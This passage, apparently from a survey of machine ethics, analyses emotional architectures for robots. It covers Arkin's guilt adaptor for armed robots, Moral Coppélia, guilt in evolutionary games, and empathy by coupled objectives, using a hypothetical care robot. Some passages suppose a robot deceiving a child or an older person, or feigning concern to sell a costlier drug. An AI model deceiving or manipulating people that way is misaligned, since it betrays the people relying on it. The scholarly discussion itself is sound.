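4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. When guilt passes a threshold, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission.
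5. At a set maximum, it loses all its weapons, though it can still do work such as reconnaissance.

The amount of guilt that one event adds is:

Guilt = a × (β − θ), where β = Σ (σₖ × βₖ) + τ

βₖ is the amount of one kind of harm, and σₖ is the weight given to that kind. τ is an adjustment based on the operator's input, θ is the robot's own guilt threshold, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a situation.

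In the main example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 |

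The third amount is 1 although two people died, because the designers treated the error as an underestimate of a single step. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and the example leaves out θ and τ:

Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This passes the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. The missiles kill more noncombatants than it predicted, so its guilt reaches the maximum of 100 and it loses its remaining weapons.

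In the general rule, λ is 1 for this robot, since guilt can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. It is therefore easy to prove that, without an override, the robot never regains a weapon it has lost. This shows that a machine can have an emotional state and still be formally verified.

Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation arbitrarily and offered it only as a proof of concept. It shows that the adaptor withdraws weapons as intended, but not that this saves lives. In the example, the robot killed more civilians after the adaptor first restricted its weapons.

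Some of the moral choices in the formula are also questionable. A robot that correctly predicts ten civilian deaths gains no guilt from its own assessment, because the harm did not exceed its prediction. The scaling factor also adds less guilt for the same harm when the mission is more important. If a is 0.5, the first attack adds 38.5, so two such attacks add 77 and leave the robot below the maximum. On the mission of medium importance, two would add 115.5 and disarm it completely.

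Whether the robot's guilt variable counts as guilt depends partly on how guilt is defined. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot need not experience anything. The variable works much like penalty points on a driving licence, which involve no feeling. It is still a functional emotion in one respect, because it makes the robot more restrained after it has done harm. But it does not do much of what guilt does in people, such as leading them to apologise or work out what they did wrong. The design includes a post-mission review that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but Arkin and colleagues had not yet built it.

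### Emotion in a weighted sum

Pontier and Hoorn's program for refusals of treatment had no emotions. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe a version that combines its duties with a model of emotion and personality. It scores each action as follows:

Expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × expected utility + w₃ × expected emotional state

Morality is the weighted sum of duties from the earlier program, with justice added and autonomy treated in more detail. Expected utility measures how well the action serves the agent's own goals. The last term measures how close the action would bring the agent to the emotions it wants to have.

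To calculate the emotional term, the agent needs a belief about how each action would make it feel. Pontier and colleagues give the example of an agent that believes shoplifting would bring its excitement to 0.6. Because moods persist, the agent combines this value with its present excitement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its present excitement is 0.2 and the two values count equally. It then expects an excitement of 0.4. If it wants 0.7, the shortfall is 0.3 and the emotional term is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

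The duties alone cannot explain why most people would turn the trolley but not push the man, because they give both actions the same score. The emotional term can give them different scores. In another invented example, morality and emotion are each weighted at 0.5, and the agent's own goals are left out. Saving the five has a moral value of 0.8 by either method, and doing nothing has 0.4. Doing nothing and flipping the switch each have an emotional value of 0.5, but pushing a man to his death has an emotional value of 0.

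Flip the switch: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Push the man: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40

Do nothing: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

Pontier and colleagues report that their agent reproduced the human pattern of flipping the switch but refusing to push the man. However, the result depends on what the designer assumes about the emotions. Greene's group thought that pushing someone aroused the strong response. Pontier and colleagues attribute it instead to distance, since the man on the bridge is close by and the workers on the track are far away. A designer could put either explanation into the emotional term and get the same answers, so the simulation is not evidence for one over the other.

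Pontier and colleagues also tested the system on new data from 153 people, who read four scenarios in which they could commit a crime and estimated how likely they were to do it. Participants also rated how risky the crime seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and completed a measure of "Honesty-Humility", a personality trait that includes sincerity and a dislike of taking advantage of others. The researchers gave each person a matching artificial agent, using the person's Honesty-Humility score to set the weight of morality, perceived risk as expected utility, and the bad feelings as the emotional term. They tuned the remaining settings on half of the sample and predicted the choices of the other half.

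The model was tested on people whose answers had not been used to choose its settings, which is a strength. The prediction error was relatively low, and the full model did better than versions that used only the moral, the rational or the emotional part. But each of those versions left out two of the three parts, so the comparison does not measure how much emotion adds to a model that already includes morality and risk. The agents also did not work out how a crime would feel, because the participants had supplied that information. Finally, people's estimates of whether they would commit a crime may differ from what they would do.

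### Emotions as arbiters between theories

The guilt adaptor and Moral Coppélia both start with a settled list of rules or duties. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) propose using emotion where moral theories disagree. Their robot would get separate recommendations from utilitarianism, Kant's theory and W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, the kind of duties the Andersons used. If the recommendations conflicted, moral emotions such as empathy or guilt would influence which one the robot followed.

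One test case is a robot that plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose. A Kantian might object that this deceives the child, while a utilitarian might approve if it makes a frustrated child happier. A robot with high empathy could then side with the utilitarian. The other test case is a robot that helps an older person sort pills. Deceiving the person about how well they are doing might keep up their spirits during training, but an overconfident person could take the wrong pills.

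Arkin and colleagues planned to store examples of ethically difficult situations together with what each theory recommends. The robot would look for the stored examples most like its present situation rather than reason through each theory from first principles. Ethics experts would supply the recommendations, and a survey of about 100 to 200 members of the public would supply "folk morality", the choices that people typically make. The robot would calculate empathy using the guilt adaptor's formula with new inputs.

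In 2019 the project was still mostly a plan. Arkin and his colleagues had already shown the guilt adaptor working in simulation, and they were developing test systems on three humanoid robot models, Pepper, Nao and Milo. But the surveys were still to come, and the 2019 paper reports no test of the arbiter itself.

The proposal also doesn't make clear whose emotions would determine the robot's decisions. Arkin and colleagues sometimes refer to the robot's emotional state and sometimes to that of the people around it. If the child's frustration directly determines what the robot does, the robot doesn't need emotions of its own.

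An extended abstract on the same design, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, presents it as a way to handle, and perhaps sidestep, disagreement about which moral theory is correct, but this seems too optimistic. The rule that connects empathy to the choice of theory will decide the hard cases, so it works as a moral theory itself and needs a defence. For instance, if empathy favours utilitarianism whenever someone is upset, the agent will treat people who cry differently from people who suffer quietly. The experts' recommendations under each theory cannot settle this, because the arbiter has to resolve the conflict between them.

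### When guilt sustains cooperation

Other researchers have asked whether guilt would survive among many interacting agents. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) found that guilt can increase cooperation by correcting and inhibiting selfish behaviour. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) extended the model to agents that interact only with their neighbours.

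Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the simplest version, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent plays many rounds with the same partner.

Each agent has a guilt level g that starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent defects. When g reaches the agent's threshold G, the agent has to reduce its guilt by giving up some of its payoff, which represents self-punishment. Cimpeanu and colleagues consider only agents with an infinite G, which never feel guilty, and agents with a G of 0, which feel guilty after a single defection.

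Some guilt-prone agents keep defecting and lose some of their payoff each time, while others switch to cooperation. Agents with "non-social" guilt feel it regardless of what their partner feels, while those with "social" guilt feel it only if their partner feels guilty too. Social guilt reduces an agent's payoff further because the agent has to find out whether its partner feels guilty.

An invented example shows why this matters. In it, b is 3, c is 1, and each match lasts ten rounds. An agent that feels guilty after its first defection loses 1 point and cooperates from then on. An agent with social guilt loses an extra point per match. The table gives each row agent's total against each column agent.

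| | Guiltless defector | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | −10 | 17 | 17 |
| Social guilt | −1 | 16 | 16 |

An agent with non-social guilt does well with others that feel guilt, but a guiltless defector exploits it for nine rounds. In a large population where every agent plays every other, defectors score 10 points more on average than agents with non-social guilt, whatever the proportion of each. If agents tend to copy those with higher scores, non-social guilt dies out.

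Social guilt protects an agent because the agent keeps defecting against a partner that shows no remorse. With these numbers, social guilt beats guiltless defection once about 6% of the population has it. But agents with non-social guilt then have an advantage, because they get the same cooperation without giving up any of their payoff to monitor partners. If they spread, defectors again have agents they can exploit.

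The outcome changes when agents play only with their neighbours. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a straight line might separate a block of agents with non-social guilt from a block of defectors. A guilty agent beside the line has three guilty neighbours and one defector, so it earns 3 × 17 − 10 = 41. The defector opposite it can exploit only one neighbour and earns 27. That defector is now more likely to copy the guilty agent than the other way round.

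Cimpeanu and colleagues ran simulations on grids and on scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many connections. Cooperation was higher than in a fully mixed population, and guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs. Agents with guilt formed clusters, which protected even the non-social ones from exploitation. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), the version of the study that Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han published in a Royal Society journal, reports the same pattern.

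These results apply to a very simple kind of guilt. The agents never defect by accident, whereas people often feel guilty about things they did not mean to do. Cooperation also counts as good in the simulations, although two agents could cooperate to cheat a third. The simulations test which strategies spread when agents copy successful ones, but guilt does not need to spread this way among care robots, because a hospital can install it in all the robots it buys.

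The warning about exploitation does apply to SAM. If SAM felt guilty whenever a patient shouted at it, a patient could learn to stop the reminders by shouting. Social guilt would not help much, since SAM should not wait for a sick person to feel guilty before it regrets badgering them.

### A care robot that remembers a quarrel

In the earlier example, SAM gave pressing Patty a score of 0.10 and accepting her refusal a score of 0.06, so it pressed her. Now suppose it has a guilt variable that runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts 0.1 × guilt from the score for pressing. One morning it nags Patty until she cries, and its guilt rises from 0 to 0.5. When she refuses again that afternoon, the scores are:

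Accept: 0.06

Press: 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

SAM accepts the refusal. If guilt halves overnight to 0.25, pressing will score 0.075 the next day and SAM will press Patty again. It may press, give way and press again even if she uses the same words each time, because its decision changes whenever guilt crosses 0.4.

The effect of guilt is small by design, so it can decide close cases but cannot make SAM ignore a serious danger. If a missed dose would now do the greatest possible harm, accepting scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10. Even with guilt at its maximum, pressing scores 0, so SAM presses.

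SAM fails the strictest test of repeatability because it gives different answers to the same refusal. But its answer is always the same when both the refusal and its level of guilt are the same. The case has arguably changed too, because Patty's tears are evidence about how she reacts to pressure. A rational SAM could lower its estimate of what pressing achieves in response. If it expects pressing to reduce harm by 0.3 instead of 0.5, pressing scores 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, and this SAM also accepts the refusal.

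The two robots would later behave differently. The rational SAM has learned how much Patty minds pressure, and it will keep this estimate until she gives it a reason to change it. The guilty SAM will forget the quarrel in a few days, even if nothing suggests that she minds pressure any less. If it also looks after her neighbour, a single guilt variable will make it hesitate with him too, although he may like being reminded.

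A change in behaviour counts as learning if the past event is relevant to the present decision, but it looks like inconsistency if the event merely came first. An engineer can make guilt more like learning by keeping a separate guilt variable for each patient and lowering it only when a conversation goes well. Balkenius and Canamero go further and argue that robots could learn moral emotions by observing others, and that these emotions develop over time much like the ordinary emotions that help an agent value its options.

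The guilt adaptor falls somewhere in between. If a robot underestimates the damage from one bomb, there is good reason to distrust its next estimate, so restricting its weapons makes sense. But the adaptor does not correct the faulty estimate. It also adds less guilt on important missions, even though the robot's predictions are no more reliable there. Arkin and colleagues' arbiter would be harder to defend as learning. They accept that the same game with a child may arouse different emotions in a parent, depending on the parent's mood or patience that day. If the robot based its emotional state on such moods, it would reproduce a human inconsistency that the Andersons wanted machines to avoid.

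### Matching people and improving on them

Designers of emotional agents often measure success by how closely the agent's choices match people's. This is the right measure if the aim is to predict people. A robot that works with former offenders might need to predict when one of them is likely to steal, and Moral Coppélia's fit to the 153 participants is relevant evidence for that purpose. But the fit is not a reason to give the robot the same tendencies, because a model that predicted the offenders' crimes more accurately would be a worse guide to the robot's own conduct.

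Pontier and colleagues see this problem in a program by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki that learns its ethics from the web. They object that such a program copies average human behaviour, including misbehaviour. They say their own robot can switch the emotional, personal and rational parts of its reasoning on or off. That would let SAM use the emotional part to predict what a patient will do and leave it out when choosing its own actions.

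The trolley cases show why a closer match to human judgment may not be an improvement. Moral Coppélia refuses to push the man, which Pontier and colleagues explain by how near he is. Someone who thinks it worse to use a man's body as a tool may welcome the refusal, but almost nobody would defend nearness as a moral principle. A care robot that followed this principle might neglect a patient down the corridor to help one in the room.

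Arkin and colleagues plan to compare their robot with both folk morality and expert opinion, which at least keeps the two standards separate. To show that emotion improves a machine's decisions, researchers must choose a standard in advance and compare the same agent with and without its emotional state. Moral Coppélia's trolley result has no standard chosen in advance, and the demonstration of the guilt adaptor did not include the comparison. The simulations of repeated games have both, but their only standard is how often agents cooperate.

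### The affect dilemma

Even if such tests favoured emotional machines, there might be a moral reason not to build them. Scheutz argues in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* that designers risk doing harm whether or not they give machines emotions.

His argument begins with what people expect. If a robot is helping an elderly woman in pain out of bed, she will probably expect it to show some sympathy. If it shows none, she may think it doesn't care. Robots that ignore people's emotions will therefore hurt them.

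A designer could make the robot fake its emotions. A poor imitation will still upset people, and a convincing one may lead them to become attached to a machine that has no attachment to them, which the machine or its maker could exploit. The designer could instead give the robot emotional states of its own that produce its emotional behaviour. If these states don't match human emotions, people and the robot may misread each other and suffer. If they do match, the designer has created something that can suffer as people do.

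Scheutz thinks that people cannot remove their own emotions and would not want to. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect researchers and companies to stop building intelligent machines. He concludes that developing machines with real emotional states is the lesser evil and might even be a moral obligation.

Some of his reasons are practical. Building models of emotion helps scientists test theories about people, and emotional states can help a machine make acceptable decisions with limited time and computing power. They might also help it act ethically in situations its designers did not foresee. He says, though, that emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions, because a machine with emotions could still decide on purely rational grounds, and some emotional reactions are bad.

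He also thinks that machines that are complex enough will have emotions whether or not anyone designs them. He compares these emotions to thrashing, in which a computer is so busy moving data in and out of memory that it gets little else done. Nobody programs thrashing, but the computer's design makes it possible. Something like guilt might likewise arise in a machine that can reflect on its own actions, if thoughts about a past event kept interrupting its other thoughts. Researchers who understood such states could try to detect and prevent the harmful ones.

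Scheutz's most controversial reason is that people form one-sided attachments to robots. He doubts that designers can prevent this, since he has found signs of it even with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He would therefore make robots able to return the attachment, accepting some risk of suffering in machines to reduce suffering in people. He thinks a robot capable of unrequited love could prevent what might otherwise become abusive relationships on a large scale.

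The practical reasons do not require a machine that can suffer. The guilt variables in Arkin's robot and SAM are single numbers that limit or adjust a choice, and neither robot has the self-awareness that Scheutz connects with awareness of one's own emotions. Designers could use states like these and avoid much of the dilemma. Only the argument about attachment requires a robot that can suffer, and that argument is open to doubt. People abuse partners who have feelings, so a robot's feelings might only add a second victim. Manufacturers could also make millions of copies of a robot that suffers, and the lesser evil might then become the greater one.

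Scheutz's answer depends on comparing harms that nobody has yet measured. He calls for long-term studies of how people react to machines with emotions, and for research into which emotional states a given machine can actually have. He adds that if a machine can have feelings, its owners will also have to ask whether they may switch it off.

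## Agents that treat other people's emotions as facts about the situation

A robot can take Patty's fear into account without having anything like fear itself. It can treat her fear as a fact that affects what will happen if it acts, like a locked door or her dislike of orange juice. This is still a rational architecture, with cognitive empathy at most. If the design works, the robot can respond to people's feelings without its owners having to worry that it might suffer.

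### From a raised voice to a decision

Such a robot works in four steps:

1. It collects evidence about the person's emotion from her face, voice, words and situation.
2. It calculates how probable each emotional state is, given that evidence.
3. It puts the result into the objective that it uses to compare actions.
4. It carries out the action with the highest score.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Patty is frightened on 30% of the mornings when she refuses her pill. She raises her voice on 80% of the mornings when she is frightened and 20% of those when she is calm. In 100 refusals, she raises her voice 24 times while frightened and 14 times while calm. When SAM hears her raise her voice, the probability that she is frightened is therefore 24 out of 38, or about 63%.

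For the third step, SAM needs to know what difference fear makes. Let f be Patty's fear, from 0 to 1. Pressing her previously had an effect of 0.5 on avoiding harm. But a frightened patient is less likely to swallow a pill because someone insists, so suppose that fear lowers this effect to 0.5 − 0.5f. With the same weights as before, the score is:

Press: 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.5f) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 − 0.2f

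Accepting her refusal still scores 0.06, so SAM presses only if f is below 0.2. If f is 0.6, pressing scores −0.02, so SAM accepts the refusal.

When SAM is unsure how Patty feels, it can use an average of f weighted by how likely each feeling is. Suppose f is 0.6 when she is frightened and 0 when she is calm. Before she raises her voice, SAM thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she is frightened, so it expects f to be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Pressing then scores 0.064 and is narrowly the best option. After she raises her voice, SAM expects f to be about 0.38, and pressing scores only 0.02, so SAM decides not to press.

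The guilty version of SAM also backed off after upsetting Patty, but its guilt faded at a fixed rate and made it hesitate with her neighbour too. This version hesitates only while the evidence suggests the person in front of it is afraid.

### Two ways to infer an emotion

A robot can infer a person's emotions from her situation instead of her face. Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2023, using a television game show in which two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or try to steal all of it. The model infers from a player's choice what the player probably wanted and expected, then compares the outcome with both to predict what the player feels. Someone who chose to split because she trusted her partner, then lost everything, is probably disappointed and angry.

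SAM could reason about Patty in the same way. If she believes her new pill will make her dizzy, and she badly wants to avoid another fall, she is probably afraid even if her face shows little. This is appraisal, but SAM evaluates events against Patty's goals rather than its own.

BayesAct instead relies on meanings that people in a culture share. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) describes agents that keep two representations of a situation. The "denotative" one covers facts and predictions, such as where a pill is and what someone will do next. The "connotative" one covers the feelings that people and actions evoke, such as how good or powerful they seem. Other people's emotional signals provide direct evidence about these feelings.

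In Hoey and MacKinnon's example, everyone expects good people to do good things. An agent that sees a good person do something bad is surprised and becomes less certain. It then reasons more deliberately about whether it has misjudged the person or the act. If SAM thinks Patty is gentle and she throws her pillbox across the room, it might work out that she is frightened rather than hostile.

An agent relies more on cultural expectations when its factual predictions are uncertain, and more on calculation when they are reliable. Hoey and MacKinnon expect this to affect behaviour in social dilemmas, where each person's choices affect others without their consent. They expect agents to tend to cooperate in unpredictable settings and to pursue their own advantage in predictable ones. That would be awkward in a care robot, because SAM might follow the norms of kindness less closely as it got to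 know Patty better, depending on what its calculations were designed to achieve.

BayesAct agents also try to keep their social experience in line with their sense of who they and others are, so they are not pure observers. A designer could still borrow the method of inference and leave out that motive. Hoey and MacKinnon list assistive technology for people with dementia among the possible uses.

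### Misreading fear

Suppose Patty's fear is 0.6, but SAM reads it as 0.1. Pressing her then scores 0.08, higher than accepting, so SAM presses her even though she is frightened. SAM's arithmetic is correct and its duties have sensible weights, but it has misread her face.

Such misreadings are probably common. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, calls machine detection of human emotion an old and much contested topic, and says researchers disagree even on how many emotions people can express without words. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals.

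SAM would misread some people in the same way every day. Parkinson's disease can make a person's face move very little, so SAM might mistake a frightened patient for a calm one each morning. A patient who is hard of hearing may always speak loudly. With the numbers above, SAM would put the probability that she is frightened at 63% whenever she refused, although her loudness is no evidence of fear and the right figure is still 30%. SAM would be repeatable in both cases, but it would fail the test of invariance because it would treat two equally frightened people differently based on their faces or voices.

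A robot could try imagining itself in the other person's place instead of reading their face. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman propose a learning agent that estimates how well another agent is doing from the reward it would receive if they swapped positions. The agent does not need to know the other's goals, but the method works only if the two value some of the same things. SAM cannot choke on a pill or break a hip, so if it imagined itself in Patty's place, it would find nothing to fear.

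If Patty's fear could plausibly be on either side of 0.2, the simplest precaution is for SAM to say that she seems worried and ask whether something about the pill is bothering her. Her answer may be better evidence than her facial expression, and being asked may calm her.

### Seeing a need and acting on it

Even if a robot reads someone's emotion perfectly, the reading won't change what it does if its objective gives that emotion no weight. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether seeing another agent's need is enough to make an agent help. Their simplest simulation was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the "possessor", has food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping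 to low at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The possessor is a reinforcement learner whose reward is the reduction in its "drive", which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions.

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Adds half the partner's drive to its own | Learned behaviour |
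|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, without knowing when the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food selectively, when the partner is low |

The difference comes from the drives. Feeding a partner whose energy is low cuts the partner's drive by about 2.94. A coupled possessor adds half of its partner's drive to its own, so it gets half of that reduction, or about 1.47. An uncoupled possessor gets no reduction, even when it clearly perceives that its partner's energy is low.

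Yoshida and Man found the same pattern when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. They found it again in an open field where both agents could move and an accident could immobilise one until the other brought food.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a much smaller agent, built by hand so that every step of its calculation can be inspected. In one test, the agent starts with 0.55 energy and its partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food unless the weight on its partner's distress exceeds about 0.91. With a weight of 0.95, it passes the food to its partner and ends at 0.54 instead of 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.44 instead of 0.19. Sanyal also prevented the partner's death from ending the agent's run, which removed a possible selfish reason to keep the partner alive.

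The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or replaced the partner's energy level with an incorrect one. A coupled agent, like an observer, therefore depends on reading others accurately.

Yoshida and Man measured more directly how misreading a partner's state affects survival. They hid the partner's energy and gave each agent an "expression" instead, a set of five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed function that both agents shared. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the decoder to its partner's. In the version with the row of positions, the two agents survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the possessor was coupled to its partner's state, could observe the decoded state and had a trained decoder. With an untrained decoder, they survived for about 1,200. When the possessor decoded its partner's state but was not coupled to it,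 they survived for only about 340, even with a trained decoder.

This method worked because both agents produced their expressions in exactly the same way. SAM can't learn what Patty's frown means by studying its own frown.

These experiments leave open the possibility that observers can be helpful. The possessor that only saw its partner's energy had no use for the information because its reward did not depend on the partner. Sanyal makes the same point about the hand-built agent and explicitly claims no evidence of empathy. The full version in the table suggests that observation is valuable once an agent has a reason to help, because the agent can give food when its partner needs it.

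### An objective that includes other people

Yoshida and Man call the coupling affective empathy because the partner's distress changes the possessor's own state. Mathematically, though, the possessor minimises its own drive plus half of its partner's. A designer could describe the second term as a reward for the partner's welfare, with no shared distress, and the possessor would learn the same behaviour. Sanyal's agent is a less clear case because its partner's distress also changes what the agent predicts about its own energy.

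In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) explicitly gave each agent its own reward plus the reward of others multiplied by a "caring coefficient". These agents have no energy to protect or distress to share. In one experiment, two agents each have to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, build a box there and leave. They lose a point for every step. The first agent learns how to act, while the second follows a fixed plan.

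| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key if it gives the second agent's reward more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. It loses 8 points by letting the second agent go first and saves that agent 8, so it does this only if it values the other's reward more than its own.

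This supports the main reply to people who think a machine must feel in order to care, which is that a term in an agent's objective can motivate it to help even if it feels nothing. SAM could subtract points for Patty's fear just as it subtracts points for a missed dose.

But the objective has to be well chosen. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent passes a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. If the agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it takes a slightly longer path. If it gives the owner a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. A SAM that gave this much weight to Patty's fear might give up on every treatment she disliked, or sit with her while another patient waited.

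Designers can also choose which changes in other people's welfare count. One of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' proposed objectives penalises an agent for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for making them better off. With that objective, SAM would try not to frighten Patty but would have no reason to comfort her if she was already afraid when it arrived.

All these objectives require the agent to already have some estimate of how others value each outcome. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that they don't address how to get realistic estimates, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. A fear of 0.6 may be much worse for Patty than for her neighbour.

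### When prediction is enough

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the ability to predict another agent from concern for it. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and scores its own options as follows:

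Score = (1 − w) × own expected payoff + w × partner's expected payoff

The agent's concern for its partner, w, ranges from 0 to 1. If q is the probability that the partner will cooperate, cooperating beats defecting by 5w − 1 − q. When w is 0, this is always negative, so predicting the partner more accurately can't make the agent cooperate. If w is above 0.4, the agent cooperates whatever q is.

The simulations gave the expected results. Two agents that learned about each other but had no concern almost never cooperated. When w was 0.6 for both, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds. An agent with this much concern could learn that its partner was selfish, but its concern was fixed, so it kept cooperating and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner.

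The formula applies only to agents that consider one round at a time. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, and is about to cooperate. A selfish agent that considers two rounds can get 3 + 5 = 8 points by cooperating and then defecting, or 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice, so it does better to start by cooperating. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, agents with a modest w of 0.3 cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% of the time when they considered two.

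Accurate prediction can therefore make even a selfish agent behave well towards anyone who can return a favour or take revenge. The partner in the food-sharing simulation can do neither, and Patty can do little to help or harm SAM. Machines will most need concern for others in their objective when they deal with people who have little power over them.

### The psychopath comparison

Critics often compare machines that read emotions without feeling any to psychopaths. In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh set out the argument that if morality depends on emotions, it seems nobody can build a moral robot. Current robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings, and it isn't clear how anyone could establish that a future robot had them. At most, engineers could program robots to follow rules. These "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would not be full moral agents.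 Coeckelbergh would not want them in an army, since he thinks people need emotions to notice morally important differences between situations.

But Coeckelbergh also thinks there is a solution. People cannot inspect one another's consciousness. A patient treats a nurse as a caring person because the nurse appears to care, and much of human moral life relies on such appearances. Coeckelbergh argues that future robots might learn to appear emotional and fully moral. They would be "quasi-moral", and he thinks bringing them into our social and moral life would be less problematic than it first seems.

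This explains how people might come to accept a robot as a moral agent, but it doesn't make the robot safe. Among people, looking concerned is some evidence of willingness to help, even though swindlers exploit it. An engineer can remove that connection completely, so the same worried voice could come from a SAM built to help Patty recover or from one built to sell her a more expensive drug. Crable's University of Southern California article, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, raises a similar objection, that human sociopaths also learn to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them, and that this hardly stops them from doing harm.

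The comparison with psychopaths is rather loose. Clinical evidence suggests that many psychopathic people can tell right from wrong, and it gives only weak support to the idea that they lack empathy. The paper *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* mentions an intact instrumental rationality, the ability to find effective means to given ends, and compares it to that of *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory. But the ends make a great difference. A psychopathic person may want money or excitement and not mind who gets hurt, whereas SAM has no goals beyond its objective. If that objective is Patty's welfare, SAM has no competing goals for empathy to restrain. The comparison fits much better if the objective is a company's sales.

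A machine might be worse than a human sociopath in one respect. Crable points out that sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves. The threat of prison can restrain a person who has no sympathy, but it won't restrain a machine that has nothing to lose.

### Artificial vulnerability

Some researchers therefore propose making machines vulnerable. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that current approaches to artificial empathy focus on recognising emotions and performing responses to them, while neglecting affect. They think this neglect promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that only an "artificially vulnerable" AI with full empathy can prevent it.

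Two members of this group, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, had proposed a way to build a vulnerable machine in 2019. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their idea as enabling a robot to sense danger to its own existence. According to Crable, the designer would choose internal variables to represent the robot's "integrity" or "health", and the robot would try to keep them in balance, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. Undesirable actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

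This idea is appealing because it is general. Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, told Crable that designers cannot predict and guard against every decision a flexible system might make. A rule against shouting at Patty doesn't stop SAM from hiding her walking stick to keep her near the pillbox. A robot whose own condition worsened whenever Patty came to harm would have a reason to avoid both. But a robot with no condition of its own would also have a reason to do so if its objective penalized harm to Patty.

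The simulations provide no evidence that vulnerability itself makes agents help others. All of Yoshida and Man's possessors were vulnerable, including the ones that let their partners starve. The helpful ones differed only in that their drive included their partner's drive. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' agents were not vulnerable, and they helped once their reward included the other agent's reward. To make the case for vulnerability, researchers would have to show that coupled agents do better than agents with a well-designed objective when they meet kinds of harm that they did not encounter in training.

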